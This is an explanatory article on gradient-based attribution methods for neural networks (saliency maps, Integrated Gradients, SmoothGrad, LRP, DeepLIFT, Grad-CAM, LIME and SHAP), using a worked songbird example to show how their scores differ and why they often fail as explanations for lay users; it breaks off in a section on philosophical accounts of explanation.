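# Gradient-based attribution methods and why they often fail as explanations for ordinary users

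## What attribution methods are for, and who reads them

Gradient-based attribution methods are used to find out which parts of an input mattered most to one output of a neural network. If a network has labelled a photograph "junco" (a small North American songbird), the method scores every pixel, and software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the photograph. Engineers use these maps to look for faults, and makers of medical software show them to doctors. The methods have a weaker record as explanations for people outside the field. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that introduced new attribution methods, found that such methods were enough for users to spot a bias in simple cases, but that users could learn little from them about a model in complex ones. There is still demand for the maps. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical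 Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with eleven radiologists in Thailand, who considered the heat map one of the two most essential things on the screen.

### From a photograph to a heat map

An image classifier takes in the brightness values of an image's pixels and outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, so every photograph produced 1,000 logits. A final step turns the logits into probabilities: $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$, where $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and the sum runs over all the classes.

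The difference between logits and probabilities matters because a class's probability can rise when only another class's logit falls. Suppose there are only three classes, and a photograph gets a logit of 9 for junco, 7 for chickadee and 1 for hammer. The junco probability is then about 88%. If a change to the photograph lowers the chickadee logit to 5 and leaves the junco logit at 9, the junco probability rises to 98%, although the picture is no more junco-like. Simonyan and colleagues worked with logits for this reason.

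A deep network computes its logits from the pixels using weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its owner can print out all the weights, of which there are millions or more, but the printout would explain nothing, because no one could find an entry in it for a junco's beak. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's results by weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. A weight halfway through therefore multiplies a quantity that has no name and that depends on all the weights before it. Most of the weights used to recognize a junco are also used for the other 999 classes.

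If the model were much simpler and the junco logit were a weighted sum of the pixel values, each pixel's weight would show how much that pixel counted, in this photograph and in any other. Simonyan and colleagues started from this case, then approximated the deep network by a weighted sum that holds only for images very close to the one being explained. The weights in that approximation are the gradient.

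One can estimate the gradient for a pixel in the junco photograph by brightening that pixel very slightly, running the network again, and dividing the change in the junco logit by the change in brightness. A positive gradient means that brightening the pixel raises the logit, and a negative one means that it lowers the logit. Doing this for every colour value in a photograph of 200 by 200 pixels, with three values per pixel, would take 120,000 runs. Backpropagation, the procedure engineers already use for training, computes all 120,000 gradients in one backward pass through the network, and this efficiency is a large part of the methods' appeal.

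The full set of scores is an attribution. To display it as an image, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each score, kept the largest of the three colour-channel scores at each pixel and showed the result as brightness. Researchers call this kind of image a heat map or a saliency map.

If the map for the junco is brightest over the bird's head, it shows only that very small changes to the head's pixels would move the junco logit more than equally small changes to the branch or the sky. The map would be the same whether the dark colour of the head matters, or the pale bill, or the outline against the background. As Fel puts it, attributions reveal *where* but not *what*. The gradient also may not predict the effect of large changes, such as a leaf covering the whole head.

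### Explaining a model after the fact

A heat map of this kind is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that engineers first train the model for accuracy and then apply a second procedure to explain it. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree, where the sequence of questions and answers is the reason for the result. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, see an irony in the post-hoc approach, since it responds to worries about one complicated algorithm by adding another. The added algorithm can also be wrong. In one of their examples, a bank's explanation cites stable employment, which the credit model never used.

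Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that even a model described as "inherently interpretable" needs to be tested before that claim is accepted. Their example is attention, a set of internal weights in language models that some researchers had treated as a record of which words mattered. Work published in 2019 cast doubt on that interpretation.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and understanding

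Jacovi and Goldberg's paper is best known for separating faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. Many authors had conflated the two. Suppose a network labels photographs "junco" mainly because there is snow on the ground, where juncos often feed in winter. A map that highlights the snow is faithful but looks wrong, while a map that highlights the bird's head is more convincing but misrepresents the model. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

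The judge cannot tell by looking at the map whether it is faithful to the model. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Measuring whether people make better decisions with the map doesn't establish that it is faithful either. They imagine a text classifier whose heat maps highlight random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with the nicer-looking maps, and their decisions would improve, even though the maps contained nothing true about how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg also think no explanation can be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, and they would prefer that researchers measure degrees of faithfulness.

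Martens and colleagues connect a reader's understanding with having a mental model, a working picture of a system that lets a person anticipate what it will do. One way to test for this is forward simulation, in which people see an input and predict the model's output. A map can be both faithful and plausible and still leave them unable to do this. Even if the junco logit really does depend on the head, and the map shows the head, someone who has studied the map carefully may have no idea how the network will classify a junco facing away from the camera, or a chickadee, whose head is also dark.

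People's reports of their own understanding can also be unreliable. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) described one of two AI systems to each of 24 people with little or no experience of AI, then answered their questions in conversation. Only 4 of the 24 reported not understanding the system well before hearing any answers, and only 1 did afterwards. Yet the researchers found that participants had trouble judging their own understanding and sometimes tried to leave the understanding to someone else. Martens and colleagues (2025) listed an illusion of understanding among the harms that explanations can cause.

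### The readers

Developers have been the main audience for attribution methods. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations and found that most explanations in use went to machine-learning engineers, who used them for debugging. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs, or whether 5 input features might replace 60. This still seems to be the case. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers who build news recommenders, cites the finding alongside a warning that data scientists often over-trust and misuse the tools. A heat map can be useful to a developer without explaining much. If the bright patch in the junco photograph lies on a photographer's watermark, the developer has reason enough to check the training data, and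 can also change the image and run the network again.

Radiologists can seldom do that. A radiologist without training in machine learning is technically a lay user, but one who knows X-rays. Several of the radiologists Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed said they read the film, form an opinion, consult the AI, and then go back to the film wherever the AI disagrees with them. For this purpose, the heat map only has to mark a location, which the radiologist can then interpret. Some also wanted the reason for a finding and a frank account of the system's weaknesses. One AI developer in the study cautioned that a high confidence score does not guarantee that the heat map marks the right spot.

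Some complaints are more basic. The dermatologists consulted for a 2024 melanoma study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, objected that the coloured overlay hid the lesion. The Thai radiologists in the 2026 study asked for a way to switch their overlay on and off.

Professionals' stated preferences are weak evidence about whether an explanation is faithful. Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026), in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, had ten British radiologists stage lung cancers with help from a simulated AI. Six of the nine who gave usable rankings preferred heat maps to feature plots and decision trees. The researchers had derived the maps from a consultant radiologist's reports so that faulty explanations would not spoil the comparison. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means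 the radiologists were judging plausible maps that no model had produced.

Most lay users have neither the developer's tools nor the radiologist's knowledge. According to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), users need explanations to decide whether and how to act on an output, or to justify having acted, and they generally do not write the research papers. Someone who photographs a bird wants to know whether the network's label is right. Highlighting the bird's head does not show this, since the head might be just as bright if the network had mislabelled a chickadee.

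Some people never use the system but are affected by its output, such as loan applicants. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) calls them "data subjects" and counts them as lay users. Martens and colleagues note that "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy". An attribution can help answer the first, which is about a model, but an applicant may well be asking the second, which is about the world. Many applicants will mostly want to know what to do next. Martens and colleagues suggest that it is more useful to tell them that another $200 of income would have secured the loan than to list the hundred most important features. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the input would have changed the output.

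Schmude and colleagues collected 388 questions from participants including job-seekers, job counsellors, retirees and care workers, who each had to vote on adopting either an algorithm that predicts job prospects or a health wristband for old people. Of these questions, 31 were about which features the system considers and why, and 6 were about how it would handle a particular case, sometimes the participant's own. Even if an attribution could help with all 37, it would cover less than a tenth of the questions. Another 51 concerned errors, limits and reliability, and 18 concerned the intention behind the system. The counts are only a rough guide, because these participants were judging a proposal, and someone who had just been turned down would presumably ask more about their own case.

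### A short history

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed using the gradient to explain why a model gave a particular case its label. They tried it on a model that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. The gradients identified chemical groups that toxicologists already knew to be harmful, and even reflected the known exception that one of those groups is not harmful in steroids. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image networks and used the resulting maps to draw boxes around objects in a public contest. Their error rate was 46.4% against the winner's 29.9%, which is respectable for a network that had never been trained on object locations. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered up parts of an image to see which ones the classification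 depended on.

New methods multiplied from 2016, among them Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews and classifies the gradient-based ones. Doubts became hard to ignore in 2018 with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), the source of the junco example. It reported that some popular methods gave much the same picture after the researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, though the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) treats such experiments as a second stage in the history of heat maps, after the years of development.

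Much of the work has since moved to language models, where the parts of the input are tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model produces a new set of logits for every token it writes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists basic choices that remain open, such as whether to explain one token or a whole answer, and whether to score tokens, sentences or documents. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) report that two of their new gradient methods beat established ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, on a benchmark that measured faithfulness by removing tokens. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that the interfaces to commercial models give no access to gradients, so members of the public cannot compute gradient-based scores for them. The interfaces also give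 no access to attention weights, which the same paper describes as frequently unfaithful.

Bhatt and colleagues remarked in 2019 that large gradients "do not necessarily 'explain' anything to stakeholders". This applies to tokens in a prompt as well as pixels in an image, even when every score correctly measures the model's sensitivity. When does such a score explain something to the person reading it?

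## How the scores are computed

Attribution methods measure different things, and whether a score explains anything depends on what it measures. The function $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, which adds its inputs and caps the total at 1, can show this. Here $x_1$ represents how clearly a photograph shows a junco's dark head, and $x_2$ represents how clearly it shows the white outer tail feathers. Either feature is enough to identify the bird. A photograph that shows both perfectly has inputs (1, 1) and an output of 1. Covering only the head or only the tail leaves the output at 1, because the other feature is still visible. Covering both lowers it to 0.

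The whole function is known, so if two methods give different values for how much the head contributed, it is because they define "contribution" differently.

### The plain gradient and saturation

The plain gradient, which Simonyan and colleagues displayed as heat maps in 2013, gives input $i$ the score

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

at the point in question. At (1, 1) the inputs add up to 2, far above the cap, and a very small change to either one leaves the output at 1. Both scores are therefore 0. A heat map would be blank, although the head and the tail are the only things the function responds to.

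Researchers call this problem saturation. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje illustrated it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) with a small network that computes this same function. They noted that covering one part of the input at a time also misses the effect. If real classifiers behave similarly, the photographs with the most evidence may get the least informative gradients.

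Multiplying each gradient by the input's value gives a score called gradient times input:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying each gradient by its input value is an idea from linear models, where weight times value is exactly what a feature adds to the total. The score is meant to measure a feature's contribution rather than the output's sensitivity to it. This works below the cap in our example. At (0.2, 0.3) the scores are 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to the output of 0.5. At (1, 1) both scores are 1 × 0 = 0, so saturation is as much of a problem as it is with the gradient alone.

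Multiplying by the pixel values does make the maps look crisper, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) warned in *SmoothGrad* that some of the crispness may come from the photograph itself, because the multiplication can copy its edges onto the map. They also pointed out that if black is stored as 0, a black pixel always scores 0. Their example is a black ball on a white background, and a junco's nearly black head would have much the same problem.

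### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. The gradient is 0 at (1, 1), but it was not 0 all the way up from (0, 0). Their method starts at a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of evidence, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. It averages the gradient along the line and multiplies the average by the distance each input has travelled:

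$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the line covered so far. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the line runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, and the inputs add up to $2\alpha$. Both gradients are 1 over the first half of the line, where that sum is below 1, and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is therefore 0.5. Each input changes by 1 along the line, so multiplying that change by the average gradient gives the head and the tail a score of 0.5 each.

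For a deep network, software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5%. With five points in the junco example (at 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1), two of the five gradients are 1, and each input scores 0.4. With 25 points, each scores 0.48. The exact scores add up to 1, the total change in the output, so a developer can detect the shortfall by adding up the approximate scores, a check Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

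"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" justifies comparing an input with a baseline by analogy with ordinary blame. When people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. For photographs, the paper uses an all-black image, which contains no objects and gets a score near zero from the network. According to the paper, an image of random noise would also qualify, though black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

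The scores depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose the baseline is (0.5, 0), a photograph with the head half visible and the tail hidden, where the output is 0.5. The line to (1, 1) runs through $(0.5 + 0.5\alpha,\ \alpha)$, and the sum of the inputs reaches the cap at $\alpha = 1/3$, so the average gradient is 1/3. The head's input changes by 0.5, so its score is 1/6. The tail's input changes by 1, so its score is 1/3. If the baseline is instead (1, 0), where the head is fully visible, the output is constant along the line and both scores are 0.

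So the same function and photograph can yield scores of (0.5, 0.5), (1/6, 1/3) or (0, 0), each correct for its own baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a starker example, using the function $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1). The two inputs get equal credit with the baseline (0, 0), but $x_2$ gets all of it with the baseline (1, 0).

Shrikumar and colleagues, whose own method also needs a reference input, advise choosing one based on what you want to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they sometimes averaged over many shuffled copies. This is sensible advice for researchers, but a heat map normally doesn't show its baseline, and a lay user has no reason to suspect that there is one. With a black baseline, the black pixels in the junco's head also still score 0, because they don't differ from the baseline.

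### Why their authors wanted completeness and linearity

Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline:

$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

The plain gradient lacks completeness, since its two scores of 0 don't add up to the change from 0 to 1. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness is appealing because it lets each score be read as one input's share of the entire change. Sundararajan and colleagues thought this most valuable where people use the model's number itself, as when an insurer sets premiums from credit data. If a customer's premium is $300 above the baseline customer's, complete scores add up to exactly $300. Completeness also let Sundararajan's team report that, for one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed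 46% of a chemistry model's score and all other pairs −3%.

Linearity concerns models built out of other models. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores should be the same weighted sum of their scores:

$$A(b f_1 + c f_2) = b\,A(f_1) + c\,A(f_2)$$

Suppose a birdwatching app averages the junco function with a cruder model that outputs only $x_1$. From the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) for the first model and (1, 0) for the second. Because the method is linear, it gives the average of these, (0.75, 0.25), for the combined model. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* mentions ensembles, in which several models vote, as the natural use of linearity. Without linearity, the explanation of an ensemble's output might have no clear relation to the explanations of the individual models.

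Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms such as these because they could not devise a satisfactory experiment. When a map looked wrong, they could not tell whether the cause was the model, the attribution method or the unnatural images that tests produce. But axioms still allow many different sets of scores. Wang and colleagues observe that each input has an unknown score, while the model's single output provides only one constraint, so there are infinitely many solutions.

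Further axioms narrow the choice of method. One, often called dummy, requires a score of 0 for any input that the function ignores. But reasonable methods can satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy and still disagree. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller input, which alone sets the output. Shapley values, described below, give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Later theorems also limit what anyone can learn about a model's behaviour from complete and linear methods.

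### SmoothGrad and noisy maps

Plain gradient maps of photographs tend to be speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues traced one pixel's gradients while they altered an image too slightly for a person to notice. The gradients jumped about, though the network went on classifying every version correctly. They suspected that much of the speckle was meaningless local variation, and proposed averaging it away:

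$$\hat{a}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + \epsilon_k)$$

Each $\epsilon_k$ is a separate sample of random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The SmoothGrad paper reports the best-looking maps with $\sigma$ at 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and little change beyond 50 samples. The same averaging also works with other methods, including Integrated Gradients.

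Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad by how its maps looked. They inspected 200 random images and found its maps consistently more coherent than those of Integrated Gradients or the plain gradient, but they had no known correct answer to compare with. They acknowledged that the speckles SmoothGrad removes might accurately reflect what the network was doing. If so, smoothing would make the maps more plausible but less faithful.

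Adding noise also does not help with saturation. If the junco inputs range from 0 to 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.2, the gradient is nonzero only when the noise lowers the sum from 2 to below 1, which happens about twice in 10,000 samples. The expected score for each input is about 0.0002, and a run of 50 samples would almost always return exactly 0.

In this example, about three quarters of the noisy samples around (1, 1) have at least one input above 1, which no real photograph could produce. *AdaptGrad* (2024) found that such out-of-range samples add their own noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, in a proportion of up to 12.6%.

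### Methods that change the backward pass

Three other methods keep the backward sweep through the network but change the rules for what passes through each unit. The usual unit in image networks is the ReLU, which computes $\max(0, z)$, so that a positive sum goes through unchanged and a negative one becomes 0. Engineers could build the junco function from ReLUs in at least two ways that agree for all inputs of 0 or more:

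$$\text{one-unit network: } 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

$$\text{two-unit network: } \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

Guided Backpropagation comes from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*. They wanted sharp pictures of what had activated a given unit, and an earlier technique had failed on their type of network. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at any ReLU whose sum $z$ was negative on the way forward. Guided Backpropagation also blocks any signal that is itself negative on the way back:

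$$R_{\text{below}} = \begin{cases} R_{\text{above}} & \text{if } z > 0 \text{ and } R_{\text{above}} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Guided Backpropagation produces sharp pictures, but it discards evidence against a class, as Shrikumar and colleagues pointed out. In the one-unit network at (1, 1), the ReLU is off and both inputs score 0. In the two-unit network, the two ReLUs receive backward signals of +1 and −1. Ordinary backpropagation would let these cancel, but Guided Backpropagation drops the −1, so each input scores 1 even though the output is the same as in the one-unit network.

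In layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, the quantity that travels backwards is the output itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to divide a classifier's output into evidence for a class, with positive scores, and evidence against it, with negative ones. Each unit $k$ hands its relevance $R_k$ down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

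$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight on its connection to $k$. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a rule that Bach and colleagues compare to a conservation law. In the two-unit network at (1, 1), the ReLUs contribute 2 and −1 to the output, and these are also their relevance scores. Half of each unit's relevance goes to head and half to tail, so each input ends up with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

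In the one-unit network, the ReLU's output is 0, so the formula gives 0 divided by 0. Practitioners avoid this by adding a small number to the denominator, and both inputs then score 0. If constants in the network, such as the −1 inside the second ReLU, also receive a share of the score, both inputs score 0 in the two-unit network too, as they do with gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues describe LRP's original rules as equivalent to gradient times input up to a scaling factor, apart from corrections such as the small number added to the denominator.

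Their own method, DeepLIFT, handles saturation in a single backward pass, where Integrated Gradients needs dozens or hundreds. It runs the network on a reference input as well as the real one and records how much each unit's output differs between the two. Its basic rule for a ReLU replaces the gradient with a ratio of these differences:

$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z}$$

Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the sum inside the one-unit network's ReLU goes from 1 to −1, and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0. The change in output divided by the change in the sum is −1 / −2 = 0.5. The minus signs before and after the ReLU cancel, so each input scores 0.5. The two-unit network also gives each input a score of 0.5.

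DeepLIFT is not always so consistent. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two other networks that compute the same function:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, DeepLIFT's basic rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the network on the left and 2 and −1 for the one on the right. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that attributions should satisfy implementation invariance, meaning that networks with identical outputs get identical scores. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SmoothGrad and SHAP satisfy it, while DeepLIFT and LRP do not.

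How serious the violation is depends on what the reader wants explained. A loan applicant would be right to object if two programs that always produce the same decisions came with different explanations. But an engineer studying how a particular network computes its output might want the scores to reflect its internal structure.

### Grad-CAM

Many pixel-level maps also look much the same whichever class they are meant to explain. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog for which Guided Backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog". An earlier method, CAM, separated the classes but worked only on networks with a particular design, so engineers had to modify and retrain any others.

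Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of feature maps. Each feature map $A^k$ is a small grid that records where in the image some pattern occurred. The method averages the gradient of the class's logit $S_c$ over the $Z$ cells of each grid, which gives every feature map a weight. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and keeps only the positive part:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

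In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid measured 14 by 14 cells. Stretched over the 200-by-200-pixel photograph of a junco, each cell would cover a block about 14 pixels wide. Enlarging such a coarse grid produces the smooth-edged blob familiar from medical software. Selvaraju and colleagues said the blob showed where the cat was but not why the network had called it a tiger cat. For finer detail, they multiplied the blob by a Guided Backpropagation map, which brought out the stripes. Guided Backpropagation discards negative evidence, so the combined map omits it too.

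Grad-CAM's blobs locate objects fairly well. When Selvaraju and colleagues used them to draw a box around the object for a network's top guess, the error rate was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for plain gradient maps from the same network. CAM's error rate was 57.2%, and it required changes to the network that raised its classification error by about three percentage points.

Grad-CAM does not correct for saturation. If the junco's head and tail were two cells of a single feature map, both gradients at (1, 1) would be 0, so the feature map's weight would be 0 and the heat map would be blank.

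### LIME and SHAP

The two best-known alternatives work without gradients, by running the model on altered inputs. LIME (2016) generates variations of the input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model to these outputs, usually a weighted sum, giving more importance to variations close to the original. The fitted weights are the scores. For the junco there are four variations: both parts visible, either one covered, or both covered. If each covered part halves a variation's importance in the fit, both scores are 1/3. If all four variations count equally, both scores are 0.5. If LIME instead tries only slight changes around (1, 1), both scores are 0, a possibility Sundararajan and colleagues raised as an objection to the method.

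SHAP, from 2017, uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. The Shapley value of an input is the average amount it adds when the inputs arrive one at a time, over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. Whichever of the head and tail is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing, so each averages 0.5 over the two orders.

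The number of subsets doubles with each added input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 inputs, or roughly a million subsets. With more inputs than that, the common version of SHAP fits a weighted sum to a sample of subsets, much as LIME does. It weights the subsets so that fitting all of them would give the exact Shapley values.

SHAP also has the baseline problem, because the software has to replace an absent input with something. The usual choices are a fixed reference value, values drawn from other data, or values that are likely given the inputs still present. When inputs are correlated, these choices generally give different scores.

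The junco's head and tail have now received quite a collection of scores:

| Method | Head | Tail | The question that the scores answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | How fast does the output change if only this input changes very slightly? |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | What would this input add if the slope at this point held all the way from zero? |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma$ = 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | What is the average slope over slightly noisy copies? |
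| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much of the rise comes through this input as both grow together? |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much does this input add on average, over all orders of arrival? |
| Covering one part | 0 | 0 | How much does the output fall if only this part disappears? |

None of these numbers is wrong. The head and the tail are each enough to produce the output alone, so the head can score 0 because it wasn't necessary, or above 0 because it was sufficient. But the scores can mislead someone who doesn't know what they measure. Two scores of 0 suggest that the model ignores the bird. Scores of 0.5 suggest that hiding the head would halve the output, which would actually stay at 1.

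### Scores for words

Words have no brightness to adjust, so for text the gradient needs something else to work on. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and software can compute a gradient for every number in the list. With Integrated Gradients, the score of token $t$ is the sum over its list:

$$a_t = \sum_j (e_{t,j} - e'_{t,j}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_{t,j}}\, d\alpha$$

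Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros as the baseline $e'$. No word has that embedding, so the baseline isn't a text that anyone could type. They argued that it works anyway because training tends to leave unimportant words with embeddings close to zero.

Their 2017 examples were modest and quite persuasive. In a model that sorted questions by the type of answer required, "how many" scored highly for a numeric answer, as it should. The name "charles" scored highly for a yes-or-no answer, apparently because of an accident in the training data. When a translation model turned "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, the score for "und" fell mostly on "and". That model was so non-linear that computing the integral took 100 to 1,000 steps. In the same year, *What is relevant in a text document?* used LRP to mark each word of a document as evidence for or against a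 topic.

A classifier has one output to explain, but a chatbot's answer may run to hundreds of tokens. The direct approach is a table of scores with a row for every input token and a column for every output token. For a prompt of 300 tokens and an answer of 500, the table would contain 150,000 scores. Plain gradients would take 500 backward passes, one per output token, and Integrated Gradients with 100 steps would take 50,000. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, built a tool that displays such tables as heat maps. Even with short texts, the 18 computer science students who tried the tool gave the heat map the lowest ease-of-use rating in the study, a median of 3 out of 5.

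The columns also depend on one another, because the model takes its own earlier words as input. Suppose it answers a question about France with "Paris, which lies on the Seine". The word "Seine" may depend mostly on "Paris", which was not in the prompt. Scores for the prompt alone would miss that step. If the scores also cover the model's own words, the reader has to follow a chain from "France" to "Paris" to "Seine".

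One could instead compute a single score per prompt token for the whole answer. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so with a linear method, adding up each row of the table gives these scores. But the entries in a row can cancel, so a word that makes one sentence of the answer much more likely and another much less likely may score close to 0.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score the whole answer without gradients. They compare the probability of the response $r$ given the full prompt $p$ with its probability when the token at position $\mu$ is unknown:

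$$A_\mu = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\Pr(r \mid p \text{ without } p_\mu)}$$

"Unknown" means that the method averages over every token in the vocabulary that could fill that position, giving more weight to those that fit the rest of the prompt. This avoids the baseline of zeros and makes the score easy to interpret. If the actual word makes the answer four times as probable, it scores log 4, or about 1.4. But the score still doesn't show which part of the answer the word affected. Computing it also requires the model's token probabilities, which are readily available to someone running the model locally but not to someone using it through a chatbot.

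In 2025 and 2026, researchers also used gradients to find which of a model's internal components produce a behaviour. Activation patching tests this more reliably by replacing one component's output $a$ with its value $a'$ from a different prompt and rerunning the model, but it takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching instead estimates each effect as $(a' - a)\,\partial f / \partial a$, which takes only one backward pass for all the components together. The estimate can be wrong for the same reason as input gradients. At (1, 1), it predicts that setting both junco inputs to 0 would change nothing, but the output would fall by 1. Circuit tracing, introduced in 2025, uses gradients to map how strongly learned features inside the model drive one another. For the prompt "The capital of France is", Eidt and Feldhus traced a path from features for grammar and countries in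 the early layers to features for geographical knowledge in the late ones. When they switched off the features and paths they had found in circuits of this kind, the model's output probabilities changed far more than when they switched off random ones.

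## What philosophy and psychology ask of an explanation

Attribution methods define "contribution" exactly, but they don't address what the person looking at the scores wanted explained. Philosophers and psychologists have studied explanation for decades, mostly without AI in mind. Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 of their publications in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and complained that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions instead. He thought the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help others understand it.

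### Why this label rather than another

A farmer in India may explain a famine by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization may blame the government for not storing enough food. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton argues that they are answering different questions. The drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why India has one when other countries do not. Lipton calls the alternative, here the other years or the other countries, the foil. To explain an event relative to a foil, we have to cite a cause that made the difference between them.

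Many causes of an event do not explain why it happened rather than some alternative. The philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. He thought his invitation from Monash could explain this, because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford if he had gone there. Lipton replied that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still have been a cause of his trip to Monash but would not have explained why he chose it over Oxford.

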